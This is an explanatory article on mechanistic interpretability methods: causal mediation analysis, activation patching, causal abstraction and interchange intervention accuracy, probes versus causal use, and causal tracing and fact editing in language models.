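# Mediators and causal abstraction: how interpretability researchers choose and test the units that carry information in a neural network

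## What is a mediator, and how is its effect measured?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine and change the numbers inside a network instead of judging it by its answers alone. Most of the work concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. To explain why a model continues "The key" with "is" and not "are", a researcher must decide early what kind of internal part could count as a cause. It might be a whole layer, one component of a layer, a single number, or a pattern across many numbers.

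A mediator is an internal part of a network through which some of the input's effect on the output passes. The term and the usual way of measuring a mediator's effect both come from statistics. A related theory, causal abstraction, sets out when a simple algorithm built from such parts correctly describes the network, and it relies on the same kind of experiment.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream then runs through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it, first through an attention block and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding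 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because every block only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of everything the blocks have written so far. At the end the model converts the stream at the last position into one score per vocabulary item, a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

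Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each computing a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets a weight, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. A neuron is a single entry in one of these vectors. Some researchers use the word only for the MLP's inner entries, while others use it for any coordinate of a layer's output. A part's activation is the number or vector it computes for a given input.

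This chain of computation is already a causal graph, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) points out. The nodes are the intermediate values, and an arrow runs from each value to whatever the network computes from it. Researchers can see every arrow, which they can't in medicine or economics. But a graph with a node for every number would be too large to explain anything. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the field's experiments and tiny by present standards, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 117 million parameters. Researchers therefore look for a small subgraph, called a circuit, that accounts for one behaviour, and to find it they need to measure how much each node contributes.

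### From aspirin to attention heads

Causal mediation analysis supplies that measure. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland gave the central definitions in 1992, and Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), recast them for general nonlinear causal models. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through aspirin, the mediator. Measuring the direct effect for a patient means giving the drug but holding aspirin at the dose the patient would have taken without the drug. Measuring the indirect effect means withholding the drug but giving the aspirin dose the patient would have taken with it.

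A clinician cannot do this with one person, because the same patient cannot be both treated and untreated. With a neural network, an experimenter can run the same sentence as often as needed, under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out when they brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

The definitions carry over directly. Let x be the base input and x′ a contrasting source input. Let m be some measure of the output, and let Z be the candidate mediator, with activation z on x and z′ on x′. Then

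Total effect: TE = m(x′) − m(x)

Indirect effect: IE(Z) = m(x, with Z set to z′) − m(x)

Direct effect: DE(Z) = m(x′, with Z set to z) − m(x)

The order of subtraction is a convention that varies across the literature. Mueller and colleagues subtract the altered run from the normal one in their main equation, but do the reverse in their diagram of the same quantity. The formulas above follow Pearl and the diagram, so a mediator's effect has the same sign as the total effect when the mediator pushes the output in the same direction as the change of input does.

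Interpretability researchers measure indirect effects this way and call the method activation patching. They run the model on the source input and save its activations, then run it on the base input while replacing one part's activation with its saved value, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for every part of interest. Much the same operation is also called causal tracing, or interchange intervention when the researcher has matched the part to a variable in a proposed algorithm. Faster approximations exist for large models.

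Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. Because the starting ratio varied a lot between sentences, they expressed effects as proportional changes. The total effect here was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They then tested which parts of the network carried the influence. On a set of pronoun-resolution sentences, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and the strongest heads were in the middle layers. A randomly initialised network showed no similar concentration, so the pattern came from training.

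### A worked example, and why the parts need not sum to the whole

Let x = "The key", x′ = "The keys", and m = logit(is) − logit(are), which is positive when the model favours "is". Suppose heads A and B both write the noun's grammatical number into the residual stream. They are in the same layer, so neither can influence the other. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Run | m | Change from base |
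|---|---|---|
| "The key" (base) | 4 | |
| "The keys" (source) | −4 | −8 |
| "The key", head A set to its value on "The keys" | 3 | −1 |
| "The key", head B set to its value on "The keys" | 1 | −3 |
| "The key", both heads set to their values on "The keys" | −3 | −7 |

The total effect is −8. Head A has an indirect effect of −1 and head B of −3, but patching both heads together gives −7, nearly the whole effect. The separate effects sum to only −4 because the two heads partly duplicate each other, not because half of the effect travels by some other route. When only A is patched to carry the plural value, B still supplies the singular one, and later layers respond to that almost as before.

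Direct and indirect effects can fail to add up even for a single head. Suppose that running "The keys" with head A held at its singular value gives m = −2. The direct effect around A is then −2 − 4 = −6, and with the indirect effect of −1 this makes −7, one short of the total. Pearl proved that the two add up exactly in linear models. In general there is a third term, the interaction, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write out for transformers:

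TE = IE + DE + INT

The interaction measures how much a part's influence depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Pearl's aspirin story contains an extreme case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, and the treatment cures the patient entirely through the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

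The direction of patching therefore matters. In the invented example, putting A's plural value into the singular run moves m by 1, while putting its singular value into the plural run moves m by 2. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two directions noising and denoising. Noising inserts values from a corrupted prompt into a run that shows the behaviour, and tests whether a part is necessary to maintain it. Denoising inserts values from that run into the corrupted one, and tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

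The term "natural indirect effect" can mean two quantities, and only a paper's formula shows which one it reports. Pearl gave the name "natural" to what Robins and Greenland had called the "pure" direct effect, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of Robins's work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in which the "natural" indirect effect includes the interaction and the "pure" indirect effect is the quantity that Pearl had called natural.

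How much the interaction matters in real networks depends largely on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by indirect effect with and without the interaction term. On subject-verb agreement, where a single word changes, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996), so the invented numbers above probably exaggerate the problem for that task. On indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", they used source prompts that differed more from the base. The correlation there was 0.509, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. They explain this pattern by proving that the interaction can be no larger than the product of how much the patched part changes, how much everything around it changes, and how sharply the later computation curves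 between the runs.

The effects of individual parts don't always add up when the parts are changed together. In the same task, replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by about 4.7 logits, but replacing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. Vig and colleagues had found a gap in the opposite direction among GPT-2 small's neurons, whose separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%. Ranking parts by individual effect is thus a decent first guess for some units and tasks and badly wrong for others, and the ranking alone doesn't show which case applies.

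The output measure can also give misleading results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends using a difference between two logits, as in the example, partly because measuring raw probabilities can fail to reveal parts of the network that make the correct answer less likely.

### What to put in the part's place

Every patching experiment needs a replacement value, and the choice changes the question.

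| Replacement | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a matched source input | Does this part carry the difference between these two prompts? | Blind to whatever the prompts share |
| Zero | Does the model need this part's output at all? | Zero may be a value the part never takes |
| Average over a dataset | Does the model need this part's output to vary with the input? | The average may not resemble any real activation |
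| Value from a randomly drawn input | The same, with a value the part really takes | The result depends on the draw |
| Original value plus random noise | Does the model need this value to be accurate? | Sensitive to the amount of noise |

The first row is the precise option because each pair of prompts varies one thing and holds the rest fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from the same words in Italian locates the parts that store the language of the text, and may leave factual recall untouched. But a part that handles something common to both prompts, such as the fact that the sentence is about a location, will show no effect, however important it is to the model's output.

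Ablation means setting a part to zero, to an average or to a value from an unrelated input. Mueller and colleagues describe the choice between ablation and a matched pair as a trade-off between precision and recall. Ablation catches more of the parts that matter, but it also catches many that matter for uninteresting reasons. In their example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may well lower the probability of "is" after "The dog", but the neuron has little to do with how the model handles agreement in general. For a question as specific as how grammatical number reaches the verb, a matched pair works better, with ablation as a check for anything the pair could not reveal.

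The case for using random noise is the weakest. Researchers sometimes add noise to the part itself. In other experiments they add it to the embeddings of key words, the vectors that start the residual stream, and then restore one part at a time to see which ones repair the answer. Zhang and Nanda compared this second procedure with swapping the key words for similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, tested on 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts. With swapped words, that peak was barely visible. On the indirect-object task, noise made one early head look harmful, although other evidence shows it is helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use, but they call their evidence for this tentative.

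Using values from real inputs reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because an activation that is normal on one prompt can be abnormal when inserted into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods often push activations outside the network's natural distribution. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists several responses, including "optimal" ablation, where the researcher picks the replacement value that minimises distortion.

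### Why reading information out is not enough

Interventions are laborious, so researchers sometimes look for a concept with less work by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. If the probe can tell singular from plural subjects, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between decoding a behaviour and finding its cause with a model's refusals of harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from some layer shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer produces it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the refusal and the activations the probe reads.

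Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested the distinction between decodable and causally used information on a task where the right answer is known. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting the directions that encoded depth barely changed the models' accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from the closing position back to the matching opening bracket, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, against about 1 point for a randomly chosen link. A similar model trained on subject-verb agreement also depended on one link, from verb to subject, in three of four training runs. Further interventions on the bracket models showed that the depth directions help compute where the attention goes, so the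 models do make some use of depth information.

In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes middle-layer activations that influence the answer although a probe can hardly read the count from them, and final-layer activations from which a probe can easily read the count but which don't influence the answer. Inspecting a probe more closely doesn't fix this mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true-or-false probe down into sparse features, which are directions that an auxiliary network learns without labels. Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features chosen partly by how they activate. Researchers can still use probes to decide where to look, but they need an intervention to show that a part is a mediator.

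### The list of candidates

An intervention can only measure the effect of the parts researchers choose to intervene on. When Vig and colleagues tested attention heads as mediators of gender bias in GPT-2, the effect was concentrated in the middle layers, but when they tested neurons, it was strongest in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. The two experiments used different sentences, which may explain some of the difference, but neither could have found the other's result because each tested only one kind of component.

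Both might also have missed a better mediator. Suppose a model stores grammatical number as a direction in its activations, a weighted mixture of several hundred neurons. Patching those neurons one at a time could show almost no effect. Patching the whole layer would show a large effect, but it would also swap everything else that differs between the two inputs. Neither experiment tests the direction itself, which is the mediator a researcher would want to report. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the type of component under study determines what kinds of findings are possible. Researchers usually choose that type before the first measurement, often without defending the choice.

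## When does a simple algorithm count as a description of a network?

An indirect effect measures only how much a part of a network influences the output. If patching one part of a language model changes its answer to "17+25=", that part matters for addition, but we can't tell from the effect whether it holds a digit, the whole sum or the carried 1. Causal abstraction is a theory of what the parts hold. A researcher writes a small algorithm for the task and matches its variables to parts of the network. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if changing a variable always affects the algorithm's answer in the same way that changing the matched part affects the network's.

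### Algorithms as causal models

Researchers compare an algorithm with a network by writing both as structural causal models. A structural causal model has a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from those of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so the change can only spread to variables computed later.

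A neural network fits this format, with its neurons as the variables. So does the addition method that schools teach, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use as a hypothesis about how language models add two-digit numbers. Write the digits of the first number as X₁₀ and X₁ and those of the second as Y₁₀ and Y₁. Then

Carry = 1 if X₁ + Y₁ is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

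Ones = the last digit of X₁ + Y₁

Tens = X₁₀ + Y₁₀ + Carry

For 17+25, the last digits sum to 12, so Carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If a researcher sets Carry to 0, Tens drops to 3 while Ones stays at 2, and the algorithm answers 32. Interventions like this can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers on every input. For example, a lookup table of all sums would match this algorithm's answers, but it has no Carry variable to set.

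### Two routes to the same state

The theory comes from outside AI. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when a detailed causal model and a coarse one describe the same system. For example, a litre of gas can be described by the states of its roughly 10²² molecules or by its temperature and pressure. Their answer uses two maps. The first, τ, turns each state of the detailed model L into a state of the coarse model H. The second, ω, turns each permitted intervention on L into an intervention on H.

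Now take some permitted intervention i. One route is to carry it out on L, let L compute its new state, and translate that state with τ. The other is to translate the intervention with ω and carry out the result on H. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes always end in the same place:

τ(L under i) = H under ω(i), for every permitted i

Rubenstein and colleagues compare probability distributions over states. A neural network's computation is deterministic given its input, so for networks the equation compares single states.

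For example, no such pair of maps exists for total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Their diet experiments contradicted one another because the total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can raise the total equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and change the risk in different directions. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect for a coarse model to predict, so the total is the wrong unit to use.

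The definition rules out that mistake but allows others, as *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed with examples. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model, where the only permitted interventions are on X₁. In a second model the two variables are independent, and the only permitted interventions set both to the same value. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. The problem comes from the freedom to choose ω, which here pairs "set X₁" with "set both" while τ leaves every state unchanged.

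Beckers and Halpern removed that freedom by deriving ω from τ. To find the match for an intervention that fixes some low-level variables, they apply τ to every low-level state that remains possible. If the results are exactly the high-level states that remain possible after setting certain high-level variables, that setting is the matching intervention. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no match. They also require τ to map at least one low-level state to each high-level state. In a strong abstraction, every high-level intervention matches some low-level intervention.

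Their election example illustrates the rule. The detailed model has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and two advertisements that influence them. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with each group's total and the overall count with the winner. Setting one person's vote leaves many group totals possible, so it matches no coarse intervention. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes that group's total and nothing else, so it matches the coarse intervention that sets that total.

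The election is a case of constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable has its own separate set of low-level variables and depends on that set alone, and the researcher ignores the rest. A falling object doesn't fit this pattern, because its mass m contributes to two high-level variables, kinetic energy (½mv²) and potential energy (9.81mh). Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, subject to some technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are strong and not constructive. Constructive abstraction is still the usual starting point for work on AI, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigm of the theory.

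### From voters to neurons

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the idea to networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with a small causal model built from a logic of word relations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) generalized the theory in *Causal Abstraction* and built a toy network in which a reader can check every step.

In the toy task, the network receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model computes whether the first pair matches (P), whether the second pair matches (Q), and whether P equals Q. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that four neurons in the first hidden layer depend only on the first pair and another four only on the second. They map P to the first four neurons and Q to the other four, and ignore the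 next layer.

They still need a translation from activations to "true" and "false", so they run the network on every input and label each activation pattern with the value that P or Q has on that input. If two inputs produced the same pattern but had different values of P, no translation would exist and the hypothesis would fail. Patterns that no input produces get no label, so the natural experiment is to swap in activations from real inputs. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. The network and the algorithm agree on all 6,561 combinations of inputs for swapping one variable and all 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources.

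Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example of what goes wrong, a network that computes the logical AND of two bits, x₁ and x₂, but stores them in two neurons after rotating them by 20°:

A = x₁ cos 20° + x₂ sin 20°

B = −x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output step undoes the rotation and returns 1 only if the two recovered bits sum to 2. With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 0), an intervention meant to change only x₁ from 0 to 1 should produce AND(1, 1) = 1.

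| Operation on the base run | A | B | Recovered sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swap neuron A | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Rotate back, swap x₁, rotate forward | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 |

Each neuron carries some of both bits, so neither represents x₁ on its own. In the rotated coordinates, the two bits are completely separate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines distributed abstraction using an invertible alignment map that gives each layer new coordinates. The high-level model must be a constructive abstraction of the network in those coordinates. In practice, researchers use a weaker version that tests only values the network and the algorithm can produce from actual inputs.

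The new coordinates needn't come from a rotation. Geiger and colleagues require that interventions on the units behave like separate settings. Setting two different units must give the same result in either order, and setting one unit twice must leave only the second value. Setting the decimal digits of a number meets both conditions, but flipping a bit fails the second, because doing it twice restores the original value. Whole neurons, perpendicular directions and attention heads all qualify, so the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. Geiger and colleagues left the choice open to avoid assuming that networks store concepts as directions. However, Sutter and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that any algorithm fits any network if there is no limit on the alignment map.

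### Testing for the carry

The standard experiment is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the algorithm on a source input, records the value of one variable, then reruns the algorithm on a base input with the variable fixed at that value. Repeating these steps on the network, with the matched unit in place of the variable, is called activation patching. The researcher then tests the algorithm's prediction by checking whether the network gives the same answer.

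In the example from Mueller and colleagues, the base input is 17+25, which has a carry of 1. The source input is 30+47, which has a carry of 0 because 0+7 is less than 10. Replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the algorithm's output from 42 to 32. If two features of the residual stream at the second number hold the carry, replacing them with their values from 30+47 should make the network output 32 as well.

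A result of 32 is informative because other hypotheses predict different answers. The table gives the expected answer to 17+25 after the swap, for five hypotheses about what the unit holds and three choices of source.

| What the unit holds | Source 30+47 | Source 38+46 | Source 11+21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carry | 32 | 42 | 32 |
| The sum of the last digits, before carrying | 37 | 44 | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 | 82 | 32 |
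| The whole answer | 77 | 84 | 32 |
| Nothing the network uses | 42 | 42 | 42 |

With 30+47 as the source, all five predictions differ. With 38+46, which also needs a carry, a unit that holds the carry behaves exactly like one the network ignores. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* addresses this problem by focusing on pairs for which the intervention should change the output. The source 11+21 meets this condition but is hardly better, because four quite different hypotheses all predict 32. A researcher who used only such sources could mistake the place where the network stores its finished answer for the carry, and report perfect agreement.

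One pair of inputs proves little in any case. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the prediction holds. For a set D of base inputs b and source inputs s, a variable V in the high-level model H and a matched unit U in the network N,

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ H(b, with V set to its value on s) = N(b, with U set to its value on s) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs in D, and the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ. When base and source are the same input, nothing changes and the formula reduces to ordinary agreement between the algorithm's answers and the network's. Geiger and colleagues credit the measure to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which used the same kind of agreement as a training target, to make a network adopt a chosen causal structure.

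A given IIA means little without a baseline. On randomly drawn additions the carry differs between base and source about half the time, so a unit with no influence at all would score about 50%. Half of the benchmark's pairs are random. In the other half the carry always differs, which brings the score of a useless unit down to about 25%. One pair of the second kind has 17+75 as base and 11+71 as source. Swapping the carry should turn 92 into 82, but 82 is also the source's own answer, so only the random pairs can expose a unit that holds the whole sum. Mueller and colleagues also drop any pair in which the network answers one of the inputs wrongly, so their scores describe how a model reaches correct answers and say nothing about its mistakes. (For the carry, the benchmark found at best faint signs of a matching unit.)

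IIA is one of several ways to grade faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues describe any such grade by three choices: how to compare two states, which interventions to try and how often, and how to combine the comparisons into a number. They illustrate this with a model that adds whole numbers and a coarse one that adds only multiples of ten. Rounding 17 and 25 down gives 10 + 20 = 30, while rounding their sum down gives 40. The coarse model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. The average error is 4.5, the largest error is 10, and the share of exact matches, which is what IIA measures, is 55%. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which introduced graded abstraction, uses the largest error. An average can hide a rare but serious failure, so someone who relies on an explanation for safety may need to know the worst case, at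 least for some inputs.

### What other methods claim, in the same terms

Mediation analysis requires less than this. It would count all the wrong answers in the first column of the table (37, 72 and 77) as effects of the swapped unit, and the answers furthest from 42 would make the unit look most important. Such effects show that a part matters, but a causal abstraction must also specify what the part stands for, and that claim can be wrong.

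Geiger and colleagues formalize mediation as a simple causal abstraction, a chain from input to Z to output, in which Z is the raw activation with no interpretation. If the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect for every pair of inputs, Z is a complete mediator and the high-level model needs no direct arrow from input to output. The entire residual stream between two layers, taken at all positions, is always a complete mediator because later layers receive no other input, but this explains nothing about how the network does addition.

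Their paper fits most other methods into the same scheme. The methods differ mainly in the high-level model they test, especially its middle variable.

| Method | High-level model | Meaning of the middle variable |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, for indirect effects | Input → Z → output | The activation itself |
| Ablating a concept | Input and switch → output | Whether the researcher has removed the concept |
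| Testing a circuit by ablation | Input and switch → output | Whether the researcher has cut every connection outside the circuit |
| Causal scrubbing | Input and switch → output | Whether the researcher has resampled the activations |
| Interchange intervention on a named variable | Any algorithm | A concept, such as the carry |

The switch in the middle rows has only two positions. For a circuit, the high-level model predicts that the behaviour under study survives when the switch is on. This model has no variable for any concept the circuit might compute. An ablation can therefore show that a network uses a concept, or that a circuit is sufficient for a task, without showing how the network uses the concept or how the circuit performs the task.

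Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from a hypothesized algorithm. The researcher assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, then works back from the output, replacing activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs. These inputs are chosen at random, but for connections that the hypothesis includes as relevant, they must give the matching variable the same value as the base input does. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

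For 17+25, scrubbing could take the carry unit's activation from 38+46, since both sums carry a 1, and the answer should remain 42. That source was useless for an interchange intervention, but it works here because scrubbing also scrambles everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. If the real carry travels through one of the scrambled parts, the answer will become less accurate. Scrubbing tests whether the answer stays the same when it should, while an interchange intervention tests whether it changes to the right value. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to select inputs and never intervenes on it, which is why the method has a switch in their table.

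Sparse autoencoders provide new coordinates at an earlier stage of the scheme. An encoder turns an activation into a list of sparse features, and a decoder turns the list back into an activation. In practice the decoder never recovers every activation perfectly, so the features describe the network only approximately. With perfect recovery, the pair would be an invertible change of coordinates, like the rotation in the AND example. The features also come without labels, so the researcher must then match them to variables such as the carry. Distributed alignment search (DAS) combines finding coordinates and matching them by learning a rotation for a variable chosen in advance.

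Steering, where a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the output in some direction, also fits this framework, but the vector may move the network into states that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues conclude that successful steering can show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

### When two inputs always agree

A test can succeed on every permitted input and still identify the wrong cause. Interpretability researchers have debated a small example of this. A system has two input bits, X₁ and X₂, and two inner variables, A and B. A copies X₁, B copies X₂, and the output copies A, so only X₁ affects the output. If the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two bits always match, and a test that only compares outputs on those inputs can't tell which bit is the cause.

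The proposed algorithm is a chain of three variables, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, each copying the one before. Y₁ corresponds to X₂, Y₂ to A and Y₃ to the output. All three variables have the right values on both permitted inputs, and setting Y₂ to 0 or 1 has the same effect as setting A to that value. The chain therefore counts as a valid abstraction, although it represents X₂ as the cause. It would predict 0 on the input (1, 0), but the system would output 1.

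One reply is that every causal explanation depends on a range of inputs. For any system and any finite set of inputs, one can easily construct a second system that matches the first on those inputs but differs on a new one, so nobody should expect a guarantee beyond the inputs tested. Defenders of the puzzle accept this, but they object that the chain misdescribes the mechanism even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that its failure on (1, 0) is only a symptom of this.

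Another, more practical reply is that networks do learn shortcuts that work on nearly all the inputs they receive, and an explanation of typical behaviour is useful if we state the condition under which it holds, here that X₁ = X₂. Stating the condition makes the chain's predictions correct, but it doesn't make X₂ the cause.

The objection is right about the definition, but the problem is limited. Matching Y₂ to B instead of A would fail, because swapping B leaves the output unchanged. The false match is possible only at the input end, where the permitted inputs never vary X₂ by itself. Test sentences can create the same problem. If they all resemble "The key to the cabinet" or "The keys to the cabinets", both nouns always have the same number, and an algorithm that takes the verb's number from the wrong noun can pass every test. Adding "The key to the cabinets" exposes the error, but the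 researcher must first notice that the two nouns always agree.

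## What do layers, attention heads and neurons show as units?

The easiest units to test are the parts a network already has, because a researcher can list them all without training anything to find them. The table counts them in GPT-2 small and in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. The Gemma figures match the totals in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

| Unit | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
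| Layers, each with one MLP | 12 | 26 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 208 |
| Inner MLP neurons | 36,864 | 239,616 |

Every unit computes a separate activation at each token position, so a long input multiplies the number of possible experiments.

### Whole layers

Later layers receive only the residual stream, so replacing the whole stream at every position always reproduces the source input's output. With "The key to the cabinet" as the base and "The keys to the cabinet" as the source, replacing it after layer 3 gives the same result as replacing it after layer 9, so the experiment can't distinguish one layer from another.

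Patching one position at a time is more informative. Suppose heads in the middle layers copy the noun's number to the last word. Patching early layers at "key" will then change the verb, while patching late layers there will have little effect. Patching at "cabinet" will do the opposite. Mueller and colleagues think full layers are useful for narrowing a search, and sometimes enough for editing a model, but too coarse for explaining a behaviour.

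### MLPs and the recall of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the noise-based form of causal tracing to search position by position for where a model recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", restored one activation at a time, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

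Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so those layers had been acting through the MLPs above them. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs look up stored properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

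They tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's second matrix W as a memory that returns a value vector v when it receives a key vector k. The key k\* is the MLP's inner activation at the subject's last token. The value v\* is an output vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

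where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ makes W′k\* equal v\*. The change disturbs other stored pairs as little as possible. On one benchmark the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but so did 99.6% of models that the researchers had simply fine-tuned at one layer.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), causal tracing barely helped predict where editing a fact would work, although it should if it finds where the fact is stored. The paper tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were if anything slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the success of the editing method ROME, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

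This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

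They suggest that a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one place can override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, which needn't be where changing the weights works best. The result means that successful editing doesn't support Meng and colleagues' account of recall, though it doesn't refute the account either. Wang and Veitch (2025) make the same point more strongly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case where optimal edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the full model.

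More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing results varied almost identically across layers in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98), but the correlation was only 0.33 in Dream. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gives better edits than choosing layers by causal tracing, and does less damage to similar but unrelated facts. This helps with editing, but Wang and Veitch's objection applies if the result is used as evidence of where the facts are.

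The traced location can also change. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt described the tower. Researchers who trace facts usually restore several adjacent layers together, which makes the location even less precise. At best, this method can probably identify a region of the network.

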